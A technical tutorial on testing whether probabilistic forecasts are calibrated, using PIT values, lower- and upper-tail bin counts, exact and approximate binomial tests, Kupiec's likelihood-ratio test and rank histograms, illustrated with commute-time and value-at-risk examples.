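# Checking whether a fitted predictive distribution is well calibrated: lower-tail and upper-tail coverage tests and their pitfalls

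## What it means for a predictive distribution to be calibrated

A predictive distribution is a probability distribution that a forecaster issues for an outcome nobody has observed yet. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) lists uses such as meteorologists' forecasts of temperature and wind speed, risk managers' forecasts of portfolio value, and the Bank of England's forecasts of inflation. Such forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match the frequencies of what later happens. Over many forecasts, about 10% of outcomes should fall below their forecast's 10th percentile, and about 10% should fall above its 90th. A tail coverage test checks this by counting the outcomes in a tail. The main difficulty is knowing what count to expect and how far the actual count can differ from it before it is evidence against the forecast.

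### From a forecast to a PIT value

A point forecast for tomorrow's drive to work might be "about 30 minutes". A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every range of times, such as a normal distribution with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. Its cumulative distribution function F(y) is the probability that the drive takes y minutes or less, so F(30) = 0.50 and F(35) = 0.84.

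Inverting F gives the quantiles. The 10% quantile is the time at which F reaches 0.10, which is 23.6 minutes, and the 90% quantile is 36.4 minutes. The interval between them is a central 80% prediction interval. Its nominal coverage is 80%, and its empirical coverage is the share of drives whose times fall inside it. For now we take the mean and standard deviation as given. In practice, the forecaster would estimate them from a training set of past drives and check the resulting distribution on a test set of other drives.

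Suppose the drive takes 38 minutes. The forecast gave a probability of F(38) = 0.945 to a drive of 38 minutes or less. This probability is the outcome's probability integral transform (PIT) value. PIT values always lie between 0 and 1, whatever the forecast's units.

If the forecast is the true distribution, and that distribution is continuous, the PIT value is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The proof is short. Let Y be the outcome, with F as its true and strictly increasing distribution function, and pick any number u between 0 and 1. Then

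P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

The first step applies F⁻¹ to both sides of the inequality, and F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile. The second step follows from the definition of a distribution function. So a PIT value has a 10% chance of being 0.10 or less, a 73% chance of being 0.73 or less, and so on for every level between 0 and 1, which means it is uniform. A PIT value is below 0.10 exactly when the outcome is below the forecast's 10% quantile.

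Continuity matters here because if a rain forecast gives a 60% probability to no rain, every dry day has a PIT value of F(0) = 0.60, and no PIT value can be lower. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) uses the standard fix, which is to draw each dry day's PIT value uniformly at random between 0 and 0.60.

If outcomes follow a distribution G rather than the forecast F, the chance of a PIT value at or below u is G(F⁻¹(u)) rather than u. For example, if the drive's true standard deviation is 7.5 minutes instead of the forecast 5, about 20% of drives are shorter than the forecast's 10% quantile of 23.6 minutes, and another 20% are longer than its 90% quantile of 36.4 minutes. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, show that the density of the PIT values at u is the true density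 divided by the forecast density, both evaluated at the outcome F⁻¹(u). PIT values therefore concentrate where the forecast density is too low.

### Why one outcome proves little and many prove more

A single outcome proves a forecast wrong only if the forecast had ruled that outcome out. A drive of 38 minutes does not, because 5.5% of drives would last longer even if the forecast were correct. A PIT value of 0.999 is more surprising, but a correct forecaster who issues thousands of forecasts can expect several values at least that high. The true distribution cannot be observed even afterward, because each morning yields only one drive.

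With many outcomes there is something to compare. If the commuter had issued the same forecast 200 times, a histogram of the 200 drives would do. But real forecasts change from day to day:

| Day | Forecast (mean, standard deviation) | Observed drive | PIT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekday | 30, 5 | 38 minutes | 0.945 |
| Sunday | 18, 2 | 19 minutes | 0.691 |
| Snow | 55, 20 | 41 minutes | 0.242 |

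The PIT values from the three drives can go into one histogram, because each is uniformly distributed if its own forecast was right. Pooling the minutes themselves would be pointless, because the drives came from three different distributions. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe this form of the check in *Verification*, with n observations each compared with its own forecast. In their example with 100,000 simulated outcomes, forecasts that are too narrow give a U-shaped histogram, forecasts that are too wide give a hump, and a forecast centred in the wrong place gives a slope.

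Diebold and colleagues prove the stronger result that the PIT values of correct forecasts are also independent of each other, even if the true distribution changes every period. They write the joint density of a series of outcomes as a product, in which each factor is the density of one outcome given all the earlier ones, and then change variables from outcomes to PIT values. Each PIT value depends only on its own outcome and the ones before it, so the matrix of derivatives is triangular and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. The joint density of the PIT values is therefore a product of ratios, true density over forecast density, one for each period. If the forecasts are correct, every ratio is 1, so the joint density is flat and the PIT values are independent and uniform. This means the past doesn't help predict the next PIT value.

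This assumes that each forecast is made one step ahead and uses everything known from earlier outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues note that even ideal forecasts made k steps ahead can have PIT values that depend on each other up to k − 1 steps apart.

"Calibrated", used without qualification, means that the PIT values are uniform. Gneiting and colleagues call this probabilistic calibration. If Gₜ is the true distribution at time t and Fₜ is the forecast, then Gₜ(Fₜ⁻¹(p)) is the true probability that the outcome falls below the forecast's p-quantile. Probabilistic calibration requires the long-run average of this probability to equal p, for every p between 0 and 1. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average, so calibration conditional on the forecast issued is a stricter requirement.

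Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, point out that calibration in this sense also guarantees correct coverage for every central prediction interval, but not calibration in the extreme tail. Correct coverage at one nominal level does not establish calibration, because a model can still be miscalibrated at other levels, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) warn in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*. For example, a model's 80% interval can contain 80% of outcomes while its 95% interval contains too few.

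### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster can be calibrated and still tell people almost nothing. Suppose our commuter stops checking the calendar and the weather, and every evening issues the long-run distribution of all drive times, including snow days and Sundays. Over the years, 10% of drive times will fall below its 10% quantile and 10% above its 90% quantile, and the PIT histogram will be flat, even though the forecast is no help on the evening before a snowstorm.

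Gneiting and colleagues quantify this with a simulation. At each of 10,000 steps, they draw a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draw the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. μ can be thought of as the current state of the weather. The ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the distribution that generates the outcome. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the long-run distribution of outcomes because the two variances add.

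| | Ideal forecaster | Climatological forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Average width of 50% intervals | 1.35 | 1.91 |
| Average width of 90% intervals | 3.29 | 4.65 |

Two forecasts can have the same coverage but different interval widths. The one with narrower intervals is sharper, meaning that its predictive distributions are more concentrated. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can issue narrow intervals, whether or not they have the right coverage.

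Overly diffuse distributions can be perfectly calibrated, as Haußmann and colleagues write, but this is true of the long-run distribution of outcomes, not of wide distributions in general. In the simulation above, a forecaster who always issued a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9 would see only about 0.3% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile. A coverage test would detect this quickly, but it cannot detect that a forecaster with the right long-run spread is ignoring available information.

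Statisticians compare forecasters on both qualities at once with proper scoring rules, which are penalties computed from the forecast and the outcome. Their expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. One of them, the continuous ranked probability score, averaged 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.78 for the climatological one. Such a score ranks forecasters well but, unlike a tail count, does not show which tail is wrong.

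Another check counts outcomes beyond a fixed threshold. The commuter might compare how often drives take over 40 minutes with the average probability the forecasts gave to that event. If the two match at every threshold, the forecasts have what Gneiting and colleagues call marginal calibration, which neither implies nor follows from the kind of calibration that PIT values check. In their example, a forecaster reads μ with the wrong sign and centres the forecast on −μ whenever the outcome is centred on μ. Averaged over time, these forecasts match the long-run distribution of outcomes perfectly, yet about 28% of outcomes fall below the forecasts' own 10% quantiles. Tail coverage tests use the quantiles of each forecast, so they check the PIT values.

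### The vocabulary of testing

No real set of PIT values is perfectly uniform, so we need a way to distinguish chance variation from errors in the forecast. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which is the claim being tested. Here the claim is that the forecasts are correct, which would make the PIT values independent and uniform. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from the expected one as the result observed.

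Suppose the test set holds 20 drives. If the forecast is correct, the expected number below the 10% quantile is two, but the commuter finds five. The chance of five or more under a correct forecast is 4.3%, which is the p-value when only a surplus counts against the forecast. This is not the probability that the forecast is correct, which would also depend on how plausible the forecast was to begin with.

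If a tester decides in advance to reject the forecast at five or more short drives, the test's size, or the probability that it rejects a correct forecast, is 4.3%. Its power is the probability that it rejects an incorrect forecast, which depends on how wrong the forecast is. If the true share of drives below the 10% quantile is 20%, roughly as it was when the forecast understated the spread, five or more short drives turn up 37% of the time, so the test misses a doubled tail probability in nearly two cases out of three. When power is low, a failure to reject is weak evidence that the forecast is correct. Even a uniform histogram, which a correct forecast must produce, does not prove the forecast correct, because an incorrect one may produce it too.

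### Where the check comes from

Gneiting and colleagues trace the transform back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933, but the usual reference is Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952). Rosenblatt transformed the first component of a random vector by its own distribution function, the second by its conditional distribution function given the first, and so on, and showed that the results are independent and uniform. He also suggested dividing the unit cube of transformed values into cells of equal probability and comparing the counts in them using a chi-square statistic.

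Rosenblatt considered the quantities together in his note. Philip Dawid, a British statistician, applied the idea to forecasts that arrive one after another. Dawid (1984) set out this "prequential" approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, and later explained the name as a blend of "probabilistic" or "predictive" with "sequential". In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, he states its central principle: a judgement of a forecasting system should depend only on the forecasts it actually delivered for the outcomes that occurred, and not on how it would have behaved on other data. PIT values suit this principle because they can be computed from the forecasts and outcomes alone, and correct forecasts give independent uniform values whatever process generates the data.

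The practice of checking forecasts by counting tail misses came from finance. Banks forecast a value at risk, a loss that they should exceed on only a small stated share of days. In 1995 the economist Paul Kupiec proposed testing such forecasts by counting the exceptions, the days on which the loss was larger. Peter Christoffersen extended the check to interval forecasts in 1998. He showed that if the intervals are right given what was known at the time, hits and misses are independent and each hit has the stated probability, so the order of the misses matters as well as their number.

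In the same year, Diebold and colleagues assessed the whole distribution rather than single intervals. They had reservations about standard tests of uniformity such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected distribution functions, because a rejection doesn't show what is wrong with the forecast. They preferred a histogram of the PIT values, with a binomial confidence band for the height of each bar. By 2007 checks for uniform PIT values were routine, and Gneiting and colleagues added the warning about sharpness after finding that the ideal forecaster and three inferior ones all produced histograms that looked flat.

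## Sorting outcomes into tail and central bins

A tail coverage check counts how many outcomes in a test set fell in the lower tail, the centre and the upper tail of their forecasts. It has four steps.

1. Choose the cut-offs before looking at the outcomes. Cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.90 give two tail bins with nominal shares of 10% and a central bin with 80%.
2. Compute each test outcome's PIT value from the forecast issued for that outcome.
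3. Assign the outcome to the lower tail bin if its PIT value is below 0.10, to the upper tail bin if it is above 0.90, and otherwise to the central bin.
4. Count the outcomes in each bin and compare the counts with those expected under a correct forecast.

The commuter's 38-minute drive in the earlier table has a PIT value of 0.945, so it goes in the upper tail bin. The other two drives go in the central bin.

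Choosing the cut-offs before seeing the PIT values matters because an analyst who sees the values first can put a cut-off just beyond a cluster of them and make a good forecast look bad. Trying many cut-offs and reporting the worst result has the same effect. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast, have about a 40% chance of rejecting it at least once (Valentin 2026, *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*). Tests at neighbouring cut-offs share most of their outcomes, which lowers that chance somewhat but leaves it far above 5%.

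The second step needs outcomes that the forecaster did not use for fitting. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) explains that fitting a distribution to an outcome moves the distribution towards it, which pulls the PIT value towards 1/2. Suppose a forecaster knows the standard deviation of a normal distribution, estimates its mean from ten observations, and widens the forecast correctly to allow for error in that estimate. New outcomes then fall in each 10% tail 10% of the time, but the original ten do so only 7.8% of the time. A check on the training set would make this forecast look too wide, and could make one that is too narrow look well calibrated.

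### Expected counts and how much they vary

If the forecast is correct, each outcome has probability p of falling in a bin with nominal share p, so the expected count for n outcomes is np. If the outcomes are also independent, the count has a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p).

The counts in different bins are not independent of each other, because an outcome in one bin cannot be in another. Let I₁ be 1 if an outcome falls in the lower tail bin and 0 otherwise, and define I₂ in the same way for the upper tail bin. Their product is always 0, so their covariance is

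E(I₁I₂) − E(I₁)E(I₂) = 0 − p₁p₂ = −p₁p₂.

Adding up n independent outcomes gives a covariance of −np₁p₂ between the two counts.

From here on, the main example is a test set of 40 drives, each with its own forecast:

| Bin | Nominal share | Expected count | Standard deviation | Observed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tail | 10% | 4 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Central | 80% | 32 | 2.5 | 31 |
| Upper tail | 10% | 4 | 1.9 | 8 |

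The two tail counts have a covariance of −0.4 and a correlation of only −0.11, so they provide nearly separate evidence. Each tail count has a correlation of −0.67 with the central count, because most outcomes outside a given tail are in the centre.

The upper-tail count is about 2.1 standard deviations above its expected value, and the lower-tail count is about 1.6 below. A significance test can assess whether chance could plausibly produce this pattern. The expected counts are also based on known forecast parameters, and they change when the forecaster has estimated those parameters from a small training set.

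### Why three bins are better than one interval

The central 80% intervals contained 31 of the 40 drives, or 77.5%, which is close to the target. But eight of the nine misses were drives that took longer than the interval's upper limit. Checking only the total coverage would miss this imbalance, which matters to someone who has to be at work on time.

More data would not necessarily expose such a fault. Suppose the forecast is always normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the outcomes are normal with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.9, so the forecast is centred too low and slightly too wide. The forecast's 10% quantile, −1.28, is 1.87 of the outcomes' standard deviations below their mean, so only 3.1% of outcomes fall below it. Its 90% quantile, 1.28, is 0.98 of those standard deviations above the mean, so 16.4% of outcomes fall above it. That leaves 80.5% in the centre. Even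 with 10,000 outcomes, a test of the interval's coverage would probably not detect the half-point difference from 80%, but the tail counts would be about 310 and 1,640 instead of 1,000 each.

Here the extra width hides part of the shift, but a small shift barely changes central coverage even when the forecast has the right spread. If such a forecast is off by a small fraction δ of a standard deviation, one tail share rises by about 0.18δ and the other falls by about as much. These changes nearly cancel, so central coverage falls by only about 0.22δ². For δ = 0.1, the tail shares are 8.4% and 11.9%, and central coverage is 79.8%.

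Valentin shows that the same loss of information affects central intervals at every level. If U is the PIT value, the "folded" value |2U − 1| measures how far out the outcome lies but not on which side, so 0.05 and 0.95 both fold to 0.90. An outcome lies inside the central interval with nominal coverage λ exactly when its folded value is at most λ. A one-sided test of folded values rejects only intervals that cover too little. Valentin considers it an advantage in safety certification that this test is "effectively blind to bias", because it checks only whether the forecaster has understated the uncertainty. This is reasonable if users care only about understated uncertainty, but the test is blind only to fairly small shifts. For example, a shift of half a standard deviation lowers the coverage of an 80% interval to 74.5%.

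Sorting outcomes into three bins distinguishes the common calibration faults. The table shows the long-run share of outcomes in each bin when outcomes follow N(0, 1). Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen drew PIT histograms for the first, third and fourth incorrect forecasts, and for the skewed one.

| Forecast | Lower tail | Centre | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: N(0, 1) | 10.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
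| Too high: N(0.5, 1) | 21.7% | 74.5% | 3.7% |
| Too low: N(−0.5, 1) | 3.7% | 74.5% | 21.7% |
| Too narrow: N(0, 0.75²) | 16.8% | 66.4% | 16.8% |
| Too wide: N(0, 2²) | 0.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| Skewed, with a long upper tail | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |

If a forecast is shifted, too many outcomes fall in one tail and too few in the other. If it is too narrow, too many fall in both tails, and if it is too wide, too few do. The skewed forecast is a generalized extreme value distribution, which is often used to model maxima such as annual floods. Its counts in the three bins look much like those of a forecast that is too high, although the error is in its shape.

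Three bins cannot distinguish these two because the counts must add up to n, which leaves only two free numbers, enough to determine a shift and a spread but nothing more. In the example, 2.5% of the drives fell in the lower tail and 20% in the upper. A normal distribution with mean 0.51 and standard deviation 0.91, both in units of the forecast's standard deviation, would give those shares. With 40 drives this is a rough description, and a different true distribution could easily have produced the same counts.

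Two bins are not enough to check calibration. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, advises against using two equal bins, one on each side of the median, because a symmetric forecast of any width puts half the outcomes in each. A single interval also makes two bins, inside and outside, which can reveal a wrong width but not whether the misses fall mostly on one side. According to Heinrich, three bins show slopes, U shapes and humps as well as many bins do, though his bins are equal thirds rather than a wide centre and two narrow tails.

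### How wide to make the tail bins

The best width for the tail bins depends on which fault the forecast has. The next table compares three widths for 40 outcomes. Each of the last three rows divides the average departure from the expected count by the standard deviation under a correct forecast, so a larger number means the fault is easier to see. For the shifted forecast, the count is the difference between the two tail counts, which has variance 2np when both tails have nominal share p. For the other two forecasts, it is the sum of the tail counts, which has variance 2np(1 − 2p). Both variances include the covariance derived above.

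| | 5% tails | 10% tails | 25% tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count in each tail | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Chance that a correct forecast leaves the lower tail empty | 13% | 1.5% | 0.001% |
| Forecast too low by half a standard deviation | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Forecast too narrow, with 0.75 times the true standard deviation | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Forecast too wide, with twice the true standard deviation | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

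Narrow tail bins are best for detecting a forecast that is too narrow, because the relative excess of outcomes grows further into the tails. The 5% bins receive 10.9% of outcomes each, more than twice their nominal share, while the 25% bins receive 30.6% each. Narrow bins are poor at detecting a forecast that is too wide, because a count cannot fall below zero. Even if both 5% bins are empty, their total is only 2.1 standard deviations below the expected four.

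The 25% bins are most sensitive to a shift, but they miss any error that only moves outcomes within the outer quarter. A forecast could have the right quartiles and still have far more than 5% of outcomes fall below its 5% quantile. Tails of 10% are a reasonable compromise for a few dozen outcomes. With several hundred, 5% tails can reveal both too many and too few outcomes in the tail.

More bins would reveal more complicated shapes but require more data. Gneiting and colleagues found 10 or 20 equal bins generally adequate for a PIT histogram, and used 20 for their 10,000 simulated outcomes. With 40 outcomes, an average of between two and three of the 20 bins would be empty even if the forecast were correct.

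To find out how such unevenness misleads people, Heinrich had more than 15 statisticians at the Norwegian Computing Center judge whether printed histograms came from uniform data. They labelled 432 histograms. He used their answers to estimate how much unevenness people typically tolerate, then simulated how often a correct forecast would exceed it. With 100 outcomes and nine bins, this happened about a third of the time. To keep the rate near 5%, his method gives five bins for 100 outcomes and only two for 50, although he rules out two for the reason above. This advice applies to judging a histogram by eye. For a formal test of uniformity, Heinrich recommends against merging bins because merging discards information.

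### Discrete outcomes, rounding and zeros

When the forecast gives positive probability to single values, the PIT value needs a random draw, as in the earlier case of dry days. Let F(y−) be the probability of an outcome strictly below y, and let V be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The randomised PIT value is

F(y−) + V[F(y) − F(y−)].

It is uniform under a correct forecast, whether or not the distribution has jumps.

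Suppose the commuter forecasts the number of red lights on the way to work with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 2. The forecast probability of no red lights is F(0) = 0.135. Without randomisation, no PIT value is below 0.10, so the lower tail bin stays empty however good the forecast is. With randomisation, a drive with no red lights gets a random PIT value between 0 and 0.135, which falls in the lower tail bin with probability 0.10/0.135, or 74%. Since 13.5% of drives have no red lights, the bin receives the expected 10% of all drives. Drives with five or more red lights always go in the upper tail bin, and those with four go there 52% of the time.

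The documentation page *pit_histogram_sample*, for a function in the R package scoringutils, misprints the formula, with F(y) in place of the first F(y−). Anyone who copied that version would give drives without red lights PIT values between 0.135 and 0.271, and could get values above 1.

With randomisation, two analysts with the same data can get different counts. They can avoid this by splitting each outcome between bins, so that a drive without red lights adds 0.74 to the lower tail count and 0.26 to the central count. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that this kind of non-randomised transform equals the randomised one averaged over infinitely many random draws, and that removing the added noise gives tests more power. However, the split counts vary less than binomial ones. For 40 drives, the variance of the lower tail count is 2.6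 instead of 3.6, so a test that used the binomial variance would reject too rarely.

A third option is to check two inequalities. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, require the probability of an outcome strictly below the forecast quantile to be at most the nominal share, and the probability of one at or below it to be at least that share. The 10% quantile of the red-light forecast is 0, and the two probabilities are 0% and 13.5%, so both inequalities hold. This check avoids random draws, but it is weak when the two probabilities are far apart.

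Rounding creates ties even if the quantity is continuous. Suppose the commuter records drives to the nearest five minutes, and the forecast has a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. A recorded time is below the 10% quantile of 23.6 minutes only if it is 20 or less, which means the drive took under 22.5 minutes. This has a probability of 6.7%, and so does the matching event in the upper tail. A correct forecast would therefore show 86.6% central coverage instead of 80% and look too wide. The remedy is to treat a recorded 25 as any time from 22.5 to 27.5 minutes and draw its PIT value between F(22.5) = 0.07 and F(27.5) = 0.31.

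Tail counts can be even more misleading when outcomes cannot go below zero, as with rainfall. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the forecast-verification software `scores`, replaces every negative outcome with zero in the simulation with the ideal forecaster who sees μ. The forecaster adjusts the forecasts to match, so they remain correct. But if the analyst uses F(0) as the PIT value of every zero, about 19% of outcomes fall in the top tenth.

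This happens because μ is below −1.28 in 10% of cases, where the forecast probability of a zero is above 90%. Every outcome in those cases has a PIT value above 0.90, even a zero, the most likely outcome under the forecast. In the other 90% of cases, the top tenth receives its usual 10%, which adds another 9% of all outcomes. By similar reasoning, the bottom tenth holds 1% and the centre exactly 80%. The three bins therefore show perfect central coverage but the tail pattern of a forecast that is too low, even though nothing is wrong with the forecast. Randomising the PIT values of the zeros makes the histogram flat again.

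### Forecasts given as quantiles or samples

Forecasters often publish only part of a distribution. During the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups submitted forecasts of cases and deaths to shared "forecast hubs" as sets of quantiles. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* that if forecasts were stored as samples instead, many samples would be needed to represent the distribution well, especially in the tails.

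A three-bin check needs only the quantiles at the cut-offs. The analyst compares each outcome with the published 10% and 90% quantiles, without needing a PIT value. If the 10% quantile is missing, moving the cut-off to a published quantile, such as 5% or 25%, is safer than interpolating, and interpolation is impossible beyond the outermost quantile. For a finer histogram, *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) describes a randomised PIT for distributions plotted as a limited number of dots, each representing one quantile. This method samples the PIT value uniformly between the quantile levels of the dots on either side of the outcome.

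Bosse and colleagues distinguish interval coverage from quantile coverage, the share of outcomes below a single quantile. Quantile coverage shows the direction of an error, but what that direction implies about tail width changes at the median. If too few outcomes fall below a quantile, the quantile is too low. This makes the lower tail too wide at the 10% quantile and the upper tail too narrow at the 90% quantile. In the 40-drive example, 2.5% of outcomes are below the 10% quantile and 80% are below the 90% quantile. Both shares are below their nominal levels, as they would be if the forecasts were too low.

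Other forecasts come as samples. A weather centre typically runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treats the results (the "ensemble") as samples from the predictive distribution. The analyst ranks the outcome among the m samples, from 1 if it is lower than all of them to m + 1 if it is higher than all of them. If the samples and the outcome come from the same continuous distribution, every rank has probability 1/(m + 1). Analysts read a histogram of the ranks, called a rank histogram, the same way as a PIT histogram.

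The divisor is m + 1, not m, which makes a large difference in small ensembles. Suppose an analyst has ten samples and uses the share at or below the outcome as its PIT value. The possible values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the lower tail bin includes 0.1, it covers two of the eleven ranks, while values above 0.9 cover only one. By the formula of Resin and colleagues, a correct forecast would then put 18.2% of outcomes in the lower tail and 9.1% in the upper. With 100 samples and a 5% bin, the lower tail would get 5.9% of outcomes instead of 5%, and scores shows a first bin that is slightly too high for this reason.

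The simplest way to avoid the problem is to choose the number of samples so that the bins contain whole ranks. With 99 samples, the lowest ten of the 100 ranks make up exactly 10%. For other numbers, Heinrich converts the rank r into

(r − 1 + V)/(m + 1),

where V is again a random number between 0 and 1, and sorts the result as if it were a PIT value. With ten samples and a 10% tail, outcomes of rank 1 always go in the lower tail bin, and outcomes of rank 2 go there one time in ten.

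A second tutorial, *Rank Histogram* from the scores software, uses 100,000 simulated cases with ten samples each. When the forecast was correct, the lowest and highest ranks each received about 9% of the outcomes. When the forecast was 0.3 standard deviations too high, the lowest rank received 14.1% and the highest 5.5%. When the forecast's standard deviation was 1.3 times too large, each end rank received 5.3%, and when the standard deviation was too small by the same factor, each received 14.0%. If an outcome of zero ties with several samples, as often happens in dry weather, the software divides the outcome equally among all the ranks it could have.

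## Testing whether the tail counts are too high or too low

Eight of the 40 drives in the main example fell in the upper tail bin and one in the lower, against four expected in each. Reasonable tests of the same 40 drives give p-values on both sides of the usual 5% threshold, depending on which fault the tester is looking for.

### The exact binomial test

If the forecast is correct and the outcomes are independent, a particular sequence with k tail outcomes and n − k others has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the tail count X satisfies

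P(X = k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) · pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The p-value for a surplus is the sum of these probabilities from the observed count upward. For n = 40 and p = 0.10, a correct forecast puts exactly eight outcomes in the tail 2.64% of the time, exactly nine 1.04% of the time, and ten or more 0.51% of the time, so the p-value for an observed count of eight is 4.19%. The test is exact because it uses binomial probabilities rather than an approximation, but it assumes independence, which fails if tail outcomes cluster.

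A two-sided test also counts shortfalls as evidence against the forecast. The difficulty is that the binomial distribution is lopsided unless p is one half, so it isn't obvious which low counts are as extreme as eight. Fay (2010), in *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data*, compares three definitions:

- Double the smaller one-sided p-value. This gives 8.4%.
- Add up the probabilities of all counts that are no more likely than the observed one. A count of zero has probability 1.5% and qualifies, while a count of one has probability 6.6% and does not, so the total is 5.7%.
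- Add to the observed tail the largest opposite tail that is no more probable. This is again the count of zero, so the total is again 5.7%.

The choice matters to anyone who uses the R function binom.test because, as Fay points out, its p-value follows the second definition while its confidence interval comes from the doubled test. For eight drives out of 40, the 95% interval for the true tail share runs from 9.1% to 35.6%, which includes the nominal 10%, and the result is not significant at 5% under either definition. In other cases the p-value and the interval can conflict, and using the doubled test for both avoids this. In Fay's example with a similar R function for event counts, five events when 1.8 were expected gave a p-value of 0.036, yet the 95% interval, 1.6 to 11.7, contained 1.8.

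### Three approximate tests

Many coverage checks use a statistic whose distribution is approximately known in large samples. The score statistic divides the surplus by its standard deviation under a correct forecast:

z = (X − np)/√(np(1 − p)) = (8 − 4)/√3.6 = 2.11.

Comparing z with a standard normal distribution gives a two-sided p-value of 0.035. The Wald statistic has the same numerator but estimates the variance from the observed share, π̂ = X/n = 0.20:

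z = (X − np)/√(nπ̂(1 − π̂)) = (8 − 4)/√6.4 = 1.58.

Its p-value is 0.114. Authors do not always use the names consistently. Campbell's *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (2005) calls the score statistic a Wald statistic, although its denominator contains the nominal share.

The third test is the one that Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed for counting a bank's exceptions. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) derives it from the likelihood, the probability of the observed sequence as a function of the true tail share π. This is L(π) = πˣ(1 − π)ⁿ⁻ˣ, where x is the observed count, and it is highest at π = π̂. Kupiec's statistic compares that maximum with the likelihood at the nominal share:

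LR = −2 ln[L(p)/L(π̂)] = 2[X ln(π̂/p) + (n − X) ln((1 − π̂)/(1 − p))].

For the 40 drives, LR = 2[8 ln 2 + 32 ln(0.8/0.9)] = 3.55. The data are about six times as probable if the true share is 20% as if it is 10%. If the forecast is correct, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, because the null hypothesis fixes one unknown number, π. This gives a p-value of 0.059.

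Calculus shows why this result lies between the other two. The slope of the log-likelihood at a share t is n(π̂ − t)/(t(1 − t)), so

LR = 2 ∫ n(π̂ − t)/(t(1 − t)) dt, integrated from p to π̂.

Replacing t(1 − t) with 0.09, its value at the nominal share, turns this into the square of the score statistic, while using 0.16, its value at the observed share, gives the square of the Wald statistic. Kupiec's statistic averages over the shares in between.

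In the lower tail, the observed share is below 10%, so the Wald variance is too small and the order reverses. The next table gives the two-sided p-values for both tails, the counts each test would reject at the 5% level, and how often a correct forecast would produce one of those counts.

| Test | 8 in upper tail | 1 in lower tail | Counts rejected at 5% | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.035 | 0.114 | 0, or 8 and above | 5.7% |
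| Likelihood ratio | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0, or 9 and above | 3.0% |
| Exact, doubled | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0, or 9 and above | 3.0% |
| Wald | 0.114 | 0.002 | 0 or 1, or 10 and above | 8.6% |

The Wald test is best avoided because a single drive in the lower tail gives overwhelming evidence of miscalibration, even though a correct forecast leaves one or none there 8% of the time. In *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016) simulated 10,000 test sets at each of four sample sizes from 250 to 2,000 outcomes, with nominal tails of 1% and 2.5%. The score test had the most reliable false-rejection rate of the three tests.

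The remaining gap between 0.035 for the score test and 0.084 for the doubled exact test has two causes. First, the score test uses a normal approximation, which gives a surplus of four or more a probability of 1.75% and a shortfall of four or more the same. The exact probabilities are 4.2% and 1.5%, which add up to 5.7%. Second, the doubled test counts the 4.2% twice instead of adding the 1.5%, which gives 8.4%. An exact version of Kupiec's test would also give 5.7%, because the counts at least four away from the expected count are also the ones with a likelihood ratio at least as large as the one observed.

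Kupiec's statistic is still defined when a tail contains no exceptions. Its formula includes the logarithm of zero, but this is multiplied by a count of zero, so the likelihood L(0) is 1 and the statistic is −2n ln(1 − p). Campbell warns that the statistic is undefined in this case, which is true of the formula as many programs compute it. For 40 outcomes and p = 0.1, the statistic is 8.43, with a p-value of 0.004. The doubled exact p-value is 0.030, so the approximation greatly overstates the evidence. The Wald statistic cannot be computed when there are no exceptions, because its estimated variance is zero.

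### When to use a one-sided test

A one-sided test is appropriate when only errors in one direction matter. Bank supervisors mainly want to know whether losses exceed the value at risk too often, because the bank then holds too little capital. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), an international standard, therefore tests only for too many of these exceptions. It uses about 250 trading days and a nominal exception rate of 1%. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, where the supervisor may raise the bank's capital requirement, and ten or more in the red zone.

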